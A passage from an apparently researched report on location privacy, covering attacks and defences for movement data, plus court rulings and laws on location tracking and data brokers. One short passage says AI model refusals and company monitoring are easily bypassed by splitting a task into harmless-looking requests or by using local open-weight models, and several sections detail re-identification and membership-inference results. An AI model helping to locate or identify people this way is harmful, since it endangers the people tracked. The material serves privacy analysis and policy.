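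*A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013) points out that the obvious remedy, choosing one false point for home and always reporting it, reveals that the person hasn't moved and so breaks the privacy guarantee. Its method predicts a suitable point from earlier reports, uses a randomised test to check that the prediction is close enough, and uses more of the privacy budget to generate a new noisy point only if it isn't. This uses much less of the budget than independent noise for people who stay put or move predictably, but it can use more for people who don't.

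A more basic problem for physical security is that the guarantee weakens with distance, and Ruth's timetable consists of moves between distant places. If the pool is three kilometres from her house, the factor of four becomes 4^15, or about a billion. Noise of a few hundred metres can make her address harder to find, but a burglar who already knows it can still see that she is out.

The noise also doesn't hide locations especially well. *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (2017) compared it with two simpler kinds of noise, one drawn from a bell curve and one spread evenly over a circle. At reasonable levels of privacy, an attacker made more mistakes against the simpler kinds, even though they lack its privacy guarantee.

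Mishra and colleagues tried protecting the Japanese traces by sometimes replacing a person's grid square with a random one. With ε at 2 or below, this hid homes and workplaces but made the data useless for studying the population. With ε at 6 or above, the data were useful again, but most homes and workplaces could be identified again too. A home can still stand out because the random replacements are scattered across the whole grid. On a grid of 40,000 squares, ε = 6 leaves only about 1% of records in the right square. But if someone has 500 night-time records at home, about five of them stay there, and hardly any other square gets more than one or two.

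### Published totals

Location data can reveal individuals' movements even when it is published only as the number of people in each area at each hour, which is all many planners need. Xu, Tu and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had rebuilt individual traces from such totals with an accuracy of 73% to 91%. Their method relied on people staying in one place at night, moving smoothly by day and repeating their movements from one day to the next.

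*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues convincingly that these figures overstate the danger. The attack matched rebuilt traces to people using each person's two most frequent places, usually home and work. Most people spend most of their time there, so a trace could score 73% by getting only those two places right. A fairer measure would be how much an attacker learns beyond what they already knew, which the reported accuracy doesn't show. Totals for small groups are still risky, as Strava's map of exercise routes showed at military bases.

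### Synthetic traces

A publisher can also release synthetic traces, which a neural network generates after learning from real ones. These are meant to show realistic routines without including any real person's. But *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains that these networks can memorise real records and reproduce them, and that a network may have to memorise unusual records to be very useful.

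Some generators start from random noise, while others rewrite real traces one at a time. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) attacked two generators of the second kind, LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN. LSTM-TrajGAN's designers had tested it with matching software trained only on real traces, which linked 94% of real traces to the right user but only 46% of rewritten ones. When Cherigui and colleagues trained the software on rewritten traces, as a sensible attacker would, it matched 76% of them.

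They then tried a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular person's trace was among those the generator rewrote. They trained their own copy of the generator, measured how close its output stayed to its input, and used that distance as a cut-off for judging the released data. Their best attack was right 98.5% of the time. An attacker who had to build the copy from the released traces alone still reached accuracies of 70% to 98.5%. An attacker who knew only a quarter of the target's visits reached an accuracy of up to 84%.

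Bouras and colleagues also tested LSTM-TrajGAN on check-ins from New York, and their attack did no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because they looked for traces the generator had learned from, while Cherigui and colleagues looked for traces it had later rewritten. A generator can avoid memorising its training data and still release slightly altered copies of the traces people give it.

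Bouras and colleagues tested three other generators, and one of them, MoveSim, leaked information about which traces it was trained on. Given one trace from the training data and one from outside it, their attack picked out the training trace 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers found no leak in the other two generators, but they tried only one kind of attack on each, so the result is weak evidence that those generators are safe.

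A successful membership attack shows only that someone is in the file, and the attacker must already know some of that person's movements. A more dangerous attack would use a few known visits to find the nearest synthetic trace, then read the rest of the person's routine from it. Cherigui and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems possible when synthetic traces stay so close to their originals.

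Synthetic traces are also much less useful than real ones. In tests with traces from Beijing, software predicted the next location correctly 51% of the time using real data and at best 14% using synthetic data. Developers can apply differential privacy by limiting each example's influence during training and adding noise, but this reduces accuracy further.

### Protecting household signals

Traffic padding hides a device's activity by sending dummy data when the device is idle. A smart plug sends so little data that padding it adds little traffic. A security camera that streams one megabit a second for ten minutes a day uses 75 megabytes, but it would have to send 10.8 gigabytes a day to make every minute look the same. Phones are harder to protect because they stop sending traffic over the home network when their owners take them out. Another device in the house would have to imitate the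 phone until its owner returned.

Beamforming feedback, the unencrypted measurements that let an eavesdropper detect movement in a home, needs a different remedy. *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* (Seif, Kludze and colleagues, 2025) proposes that devices randomise the angles they report, which wouldn't require a new message format. In simulations, an eavesdropper trying to tell whether someone was stationary, walking, jogging or running was wrong 19% of the time without protection. When the device replaced 30% of the angles with random nearby values, the error rate passed 50%, and the router's aimed signal kept more than 75% of its ideal strength on average. Replacing all the angles raised the error rate to about 73%, close to guessing, but roughly halved the signal strength. About 70% of packets would then be lost on a connection that needed at least 80% of the ideal strength.

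These results don't show that the method would hide whether anyone is home. A burglar doesn't need to know whether Ruth is walking or jogging, and can listen for much longer than the five seconds in the simulation. The formal guarantee covers one report at a time, but the simulated device sent a thousand a second. Seif and colleagues argue that the total leakage stays under control because it grows only with the square root of the number of reports. But for 10,000 reports with ε = 0.1, the total is still about 10, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of 22,000.

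A home battery can mask electricity use by charging when the household uses little and supplying power when it uses a lot, so that the meter records a steady flow. Suppose Ruth uses 7 kilowatt-hours on a normal day, of which her fridge and other background devices account for 2.9. A battery that stores about 4 kilowatt-hours could smooth out her cooking and television use and hide her absence during an evening at the pool. It would cost far more than a lamp on a timer and waste some of the energy it stored. It also couldn't hide a two-week holiday unless something in the house used the 4.1 kilowatt-hours a day that Ruth normally adds to the background use. That would take 57 kilowatt-hours over the two weeks, or about $17 of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

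For microphones, filters that remove speech protect conversations but leave the sounds that reveal a routine.

### Limiting what agents can find and do

Someone with a location trace still has to look up who lives at the address it reveals. Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence against automated identification. They recommend that platforms detect automated visitors, restrict bulk downloads and limit how fast anyone can request user data.

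Rate limits protect against mass collection much better than they protect any one person. If a directory allows each visitor 100 lookups a day, one visitor would need 27 years to look up a million addresses, though an attacker with a thousand fake accounts could finish in ten days. An attacker who is after only one person needs a single lookup, which the limit allows. Rate limits also hinder researchers, journalists and search engines, who have good reasons to collect public pages.

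Model refusals and monitoring by AI companies are weak against an attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking requests, and neither protects against an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. Limits on access to the directory still apply to a local model, because it has to fetch the page from the directory.

### What individuals can do and what takes a company

Ruth can do quite a lot about her own phone. She can deny location access to apps that don't need it, give the weather app only her approximate location, and delete or block the advertising identifier. She can make her runs private, or start recording a few streets from home in a different direction each time, so that the app never records the hidden distance. She can post about the pool after she gets back, or not at all. Changing the passwords that a former partner might know would probably protect her more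 than any of the mathematical methods above.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that people who post under a pseudonym ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them. If so, a language model probably can too.

Some protections are outside the control of the person being tracked. She can't round the distances that a fitness app publishes, change what her Wi-Fi devices send to the router, set a privacy budget for a dataset she is in, limit how many addresses a stranger looks up, or take back locations that a broker has already sold.

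Companies also choose the default settings, which matter because many people never change them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that Strava "basically put the onus on users" after the criticism of its map. The platform had seven privacy settings, some of which users could change only in a web browser, and every stronger option was off by default.

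## Legal limits on collecting, buying and using movement data

The law may require a company to protect data on its users' movements even when the company has no commercial reason to do so. Laws can restrict collecting movement data, selling them, drawing inferences from them, or using those inferences. Most American rules restrict only one or two of these steps, often for one kind of organisation, and very few restrict inference. European Union law formally covers all four, but location data from Europe are still on sale.

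### From GPS trackers to phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a "search", and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't limit police activity that isn't a search. It mainly governs how the government collects data, and it doesn't apply to burglars, former partners, foreign spies or companies acting for themselves.

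Following a car on public roads was traditionally not a search, even with a radio beeper inside the car. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search because the agents had physically intruded on his property. That reasoning doesn't protect someone whose own phone reports their location. But five of the nine justices also thought that such long tracking invaded privacy in itself. GPS had made it hundreds of times cheaper to follow someone for weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that this used to be so "difficult and costly" that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect them not to.

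In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to records of the cell towers a phone had connected to. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

In 2021, a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to Baltimore's use of planes that photographed most of the city by day. The city argued that the images showed only anonymous dots. The judges ruled, eight to seven, that using the images without a warrant was unconstitutional, because people's movements are so distinctive and habitual that a few points are usually enough to identify them. Researchers who measure unicity make the same argument. The ruling binds governments in only five states, and the city had already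 ended the programme.

### The Chatrie ruling

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, dealt with the shorter periods that *Carpenter* had left open. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but camera footage and witnesses suggested that he had been talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant that required Google to search its Location History, a record of users' positions taken about every two minutes and accurate to about 20 metres. Google produced the data in three steps:

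1. It gave police unnamed location data for the 19 devices within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three, and Google gave their owners' names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth, argued instead that the location record was Chatrie's own property, like a diary he had left with someone else.

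The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information. Police can also choose which two hours they want from a full record of someone's movements. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private house for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan's most convincing argument was that police can't know where someone went until they look, so whether looking is a search can't depend on what they find.

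The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose their expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a company, such as cheques or dialled phone numbers. The majority declined to apply it, reasoning that location records reveal far more than cheques and that people don't really "share" them by using a phone in the ordinary way. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their phones might not "work correctly" without it, but hadn't said how often or how precisely it would record their location.

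Alito, who was one of the five in *Jones*, wrote the main dissent. He argued that *Carpenter* concerned long, comprehensive and unavoidable tracking, whereas this search covered two hours, centred on a public place and relied on a feature that most Google account holders did not use. He also asked why location records deserve protection when there is still none for bank records, which can show donations and visits to clinics. This objection has some force, because the majority's distinction between the two is a matter of degree. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also dissented, but said she did not disagree with *Carpenter*.

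The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid. She pointed out that police had first asked for further data on all 19 devices and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, write that the future of geofence warrants depends heavily on the standard that lower courts choose. Most would be impossible if police need probable cause to suspect everybody inside the circle, but many would survive if it is enough that everybody there is either a suspect or a possible witness.

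Chatrie himself will probably not benefit from the ruling. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will almost certainly admit the evidence because police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google had already moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But other companies still hold precise location data, and police will now normally need a warrant to demand it.

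### Whether the government can buy what it can't demand

In March 2026, the FBI confirmed that it buys location data. Three years earlier, its director had told the Senate that it used to do so but had stopped. Other agencies have bought such data for years. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes contracts worth millions of dollars with the broker Venntel and the analytics company Babel Street. In its marketing to the Department of Homeland Security, Venntel promised that its data could help "discover pattern of life". The department's inspector general found in 2023 that three of its agencies had bought location data without following the department's privacy policies. One border agency had run more than 55,000 queries in two years, and one of its employees had used the data to track coworkers.

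The government has defended these purchases with three arguments, and *Chatrie* affects each differently.

Consent is now the weakest justification for police access to data brokers' movement data. The broker Venntel told clients that its data were entirely "opt-in", but the Court refused to treat switching on a phone feature as agreement to police access, and people know even less about brokers than about Google.

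The argument that the data are anonymous is also weaker now. In a memo, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly distinguished purchased data from the records in *Carpenter* because the purchased data carry advertising identifiers, not names or phone numbers. But the data Google supplied in its first two steps had no names either, and the majority didn't treat that as ruling out a search. An advertising identifier also provides little anonymity now that agents can often link a location trace to a name.

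The remaining argument, that a purchase isn't compulsion, is the hardest to answer. The broker is willing to sell, and private companies can buy the same data. Kagan's opinion describes police who "demand" information, and a court could limit the ruling to that situation. Laperruque and Ringrose reply that if phone users haven't agreed to let their data pass freely to the government, it shouldn't matter whether the government paid. Their view fits the Court's reasoning better, but the Court didn't decide the question, and Resch found no other court that had directly decided it.

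A test case may take years to appear because defendants can challenge evidence only after learning where it came from. Babel Street's published terms for its phone-tracking tool forbade customers to cite the data in court. An agency can use purchased data to find a suspect, then build the case from other evidence.

Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* describes three bills that would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying sensitive data but still let them obtain it with whatever warrant, court order or subpoena the law requires. One of them, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026, supporters tried to attach similar rules to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications.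 Congress enacted no such rules, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Resch explains that existing approvals should let collection continue until about March 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Opponents of the bills say it makes little sense to forbid the FBI to buy data that a marketing company can buy. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for the bills, answers that marketing companies can't arrest or deport anyone. That is a good reason to treat the government more strictly, but the objection does point to a limit of the bills, which would let brokers go on selling to everyone else. Montana has had a similar rule since 2025, but it binds only the state's own agencies.

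### Plate readers

Judges disagree about whether *Chatrie* applies to license plate readers, and parts of the ruling support each side. The majority distinguished its old beeper case partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, where anyone could see it. Plate readers also record cars only on public roads. But the majority worried about databases that record everybody and let police look back in time, and plate readers feed that kind of database.

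The first major ruling in favour of drivers came on 1 October 2026. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a deputy in Tulsa County saw a car with a California plate change lanes without signalling. He looked up the plate in Flock's national database and found some 50 sightings in several states over a month. He then questioned the driver about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. She accepted that plate readers record less than phones do, but ruled that police can't passively catalogue someone's whereabouts for a long period and consult the record whenever convenient.

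Another federal judge, Bill Lewis of Alabama, rejected her reasoning in November. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he described each record as a "snapshot" of a car on a public road and declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. Other courts, including one in Ohio, have also sided with the police, according to *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera* (Frank, 2026). But the law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases point towards plate readers being unconstitutional. Most earlier rulings upheld their use, and none of these trial judges' decisions binds another court.

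A case from Norfolk, Virginia, could be more influential. Flock cameras there recorded two residents' cars 475 and 325 times in about four months, according to Courthouse News. Judge Mark Davis ruled in January that pictures taken at separate places don't capture "the whole of a person's movements". The residents appealed to the court that had ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance, which also recorded only what happened outdoors.

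The Norfolk figures work out at about four and three sightings a day, compared with 101 a day for the phone in *Carpenter* and 720 for Location History. That difference gives Davis's view some support, but the number of sightings is a poor guide to what they reveal. Hundreds of sightings on one commuter road might show only that somebody travels to work, while a few on Tuesday evenings could show when Ruth's house is empty.

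### Inferences from records the police already hold

Courts have considered inference mainly when deciding whether police needed a warrant to obtain data. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The majority held that this was a search, even though the imager showed only warm patches on the outside and officers had to infer the rest. The dissenting justices thought this made the imaging harmless, but the Court repeated in *Carpenter* that police can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by relying on inference.

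*Kyllo* probably stops police from using Wi-Fi signals to check whether someone is home without a warrant. However, the ruling covers technology that isn't in general public use, and researchers have done this with a laptop and an ordinary Wi-Fi card. Household electricity records have some protection too. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a city-owned utility conducted a search when it recorded customers' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings reveal what happens inside a home. The court allowed the programme because the city was running an electricity grid and not looking for crimes.

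Once police hold records lawfully, they can generally analyse them as they like. *Chatrie* may reinforce this. If a search's lawfulness is fixed when it starts, regardless of what it turns up, then a forecast that software later produces from the same records doesn't obviously count as a new search. In a brief for the Norfolk appeal, the privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that plate records become more invasive when police combine them with other data to infer who people are. But a court that agreed might require a warrant for the plate records without regulating the analysis.

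The amendment applies again when an officer acts. Stopping a driver requires reasonable suspicion of a crime or a traffic violation. This is a modest safeguard, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that a real violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. Alek Schott won his case against a Texas county on evidence that there had been no violation. A driver who had drifted over the line would have found it much harder to challenge the software or hunch behind the stop.

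Limits on how long police keep data restrict inference more directly. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for, so readings of other plates can't build up into a pattern. Virginia lets police keep readings for 21 days, which covers three Tuesdays in Ruth's case.

### Private collection and sale in the United States

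The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and since 2024 it has used that power against several location brokers. States and other federal agencies have added narrower rules.

| Rule | What it governs | Main requirement | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders against X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla (2024 and 2025) | Sale and use; for Mobilewalla, also collection from advertising auctions | No sale of data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship | Every other broker, and most ordinary places |
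| Maryland and Oregon privacy laws | Sale | No sale of locations accurate to within 1,750 feet (533 metres), even with consent | Coarser locations, people in most other states, and collection for a company's own use |
| California's Delete Act | Storage and sale | Registered brokers must delete a resident's data after a single request to a state website | Data that an app collected directly from its users, and copies that brokers have already sold |
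| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (2024) | Sale and transfer abroad | Brokers can't supply sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control | Companies passing on data they collected from their own customers |
| Justice Department rule on bulk data (2025) | Sale and transfer abroad | No sale of precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices to those four countries, Cuba or Venezuela | Sales within the United States |

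Resch reports that the FTC alleged Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel handled more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, and that customers could follow a single device continuously. The FTC's order restricts data about sensitive places but makes exceptions for some national security and law enforcement work, so it doesn't end government purchases.

Removing sensitive places protects people mainly from embarrassment and discrimination. Ruth's afternoon at the hospital would disappear from the file, but her surgery and swimming pool would stay. The Mobilewalla order also forbids selling data that reveal someone's private home. That might not hide Ruth's timetable from somebody who already knew her address and which trace was hers. If a broker deleted only the points at her house, every remaining point would show a time when her phone was somewhere else.

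The orders also bind only the companies they name. A broker that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation, but a company not under an order usually risks only being placed under one.

The bans in Maryland and Oregon are much broader because they cover every business above a certain size. Their weakness is that they apply only to "precise" location data, which means data that places someone within a radius of 533 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 0.9 square kilometres, almost as much as the areas in Farzanehfar and colleagues' phone records, in which a few points still singled out nearly everyone. A broker could blur its data just enough to sell them legally and still leave most people's traces unique. But the blurring would hide which house Ruth lives in, which would make it much harder to put a name to her trace.

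California's website for deletion requests opened in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests in August. Brokers must check the site at least every 45 days and delete any data they have collected since, which matters because a phone keeps producing new location data. But most location files contain no names, so a broker may be unable to find a person's records unless that person supplies their phone's advertising identifier.

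People at particular risk have some further rights. After the attack on Judge Esther Salas's family, New Jersey let judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies remove their home addresses, and Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. These laws govern publication and sale, and most victims of stalking don't qualify. New Hampshire's highest court ruled more broadly in 2003, in the case of Amy Boyer, whose killer had bought her workplace address. It held that an information broker must take reasonable care not to expose people to foreseeable harm, because stalking is a known risk of selling such information. Other states don't have to follow the ruling.

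The rules on foreign sales are meant to keep adversaries from tracking soldiers and officials. The Justice Department's rule applies even if the data carry no names, and at listed government sites it covers data from any number of devices. American sellers must also make other foreign buyers promise not to resell the data to the six countries. But this promise is hard to police, and neither measure stops an intelligence service from using a front company, stealing the data or getting a free sample. American commanders were still receiving reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data a year after the rule took effect.

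### Europe's test of who is identifiable

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "personal data", meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If a location file counts as personal data, whoever holds it needs a legal basis for collecting, selling, analysing or otherwise using it, and the people in it have rights such as deletion. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so a company that sells location traces has a strong reason to call them anonymous.

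Under Recital 26, a passage that explains how to read the regulation, a person is identifiable if someone has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including by singling them out. Courts and regulators have to consider objective factors such as "the costs of and the amount of time required for identification", along with current technology and its development.

Cheap re-identification therefore changes the legal status of movement data as well as the danger it poses. Krumm's software named very few drivers, so a publisher in 2007 could have argued that identifying the rest would take an unreasonable amount of work. That is hard to argue now, because the agents in Thees and colleagues' Swiss test needed only minutes and about two dollars per trace, and often found the right name. The researchers couldn't fully identify some participants, but nobody can tell in advance which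 traces those will be, so the safe course is to treat the whole file as personal data.

The EU's highest court has ruled that whether data is personal depends partly on who holds it. In *Breyer* (2016), it ruled that an IP address can be personal data for a website that has a legal way to get the user's name from an internet provider. It also said that a method of identifying someone isn't reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, it ruled that data with codes in place of names may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone.

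This ruling could help location brokers less than it first appears. The case concerned written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy, which had no access to the key linking the comments to the people who wrote them. Someone who buys a location trace doesn't need a key, because the trace shows where the person lives and works. As AI agents that can look up those addresses get cheaper, fewer recipients will be able to claim they have no realistic way to identify the person.

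The reference in *Breyer* to illegal methods is more troubling. A buyer that is forbidden to identify anyone could argue that the data are therefore anonymous in its hands, but a thief who steals the file will ignore the prohibition. The UK's data protection regulator partly addresses this problem by asking whether a hypothetical "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet and public records, but has no specialist skills. Language-model agents supply some of those skills, so data that passed the test a few years ago might fail it now.

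In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that data would count as personal only for a holder who could reasonably identify the person it relates to. Data protection authorities objected that this would narrow the definition of personal data.

The GDPR is also unusual in regulating inference directly. Its definition of profiling includes using software to analyse or predict a person's "location or movements", which covers almost any software that infers a person's routine from location data. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. By the same reasoning, a record of repeated visits to a cancer clinic would be health data even if it contained only coordinates.

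Regulators have enforced these rules unevenly against those who handle location data. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6 million) for sharing users' locations and other details with advertisers without valid consent, and its courts have upheld the fine. France's regulator fined the scooter company Cityscoot €125,000 in 2023 for recording each hired scooter's position every 30 seconds, which it considered more than the service needed. But about six years after the GDPR took effect, brokers gave journalists free samples of location data from Belgium. Regulators struggle to establish who broke the law because an app may have its users' consent, a broker may be outside Europe, and the data may pass through several companies.

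The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. This exemption may cover a former partner looking at a shared account, but not someone who points a camera at a public street. National security agencies are also exempt, and police follow a separate directive.

### Stalking and drones

Stalking laws limit how people can use movement data. American federal law makes it a crime to harass or watch someone in a way that causes substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious harm, including by electronic means. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act lists following, watching and spying on a person as examples of stalking. Many American states also make it a crime to put a tracker on someone's car without consent.

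Stalking laws cover former partners, who fall outside most privacy rules, and police can enforce them without showing how the offender learned the victim's routine. But they usually apply only to repeated behaviour. A person who works out someone's timetable from a purchased file and never contacts them may not have committed stalking, and a burglar who uses the timetable for a single break-in commits burglary rather than stalking.

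Drone laws mostly regulate flight, and the usual limits on height and distance exist mainly to prevent accidents. A pilot who obeys them can still film the same driveway every week. In Europe, the GDPR may apply to the recording. In the United States, protection depends on the state. Florida, for example, bars private individuals from using drones to record people on private property where they can reasonably expect privacy, and requires police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that police in an ordinary plane could look into a fenced garden without a warrant, but it hasn't ruled on daily surveillance by drone.
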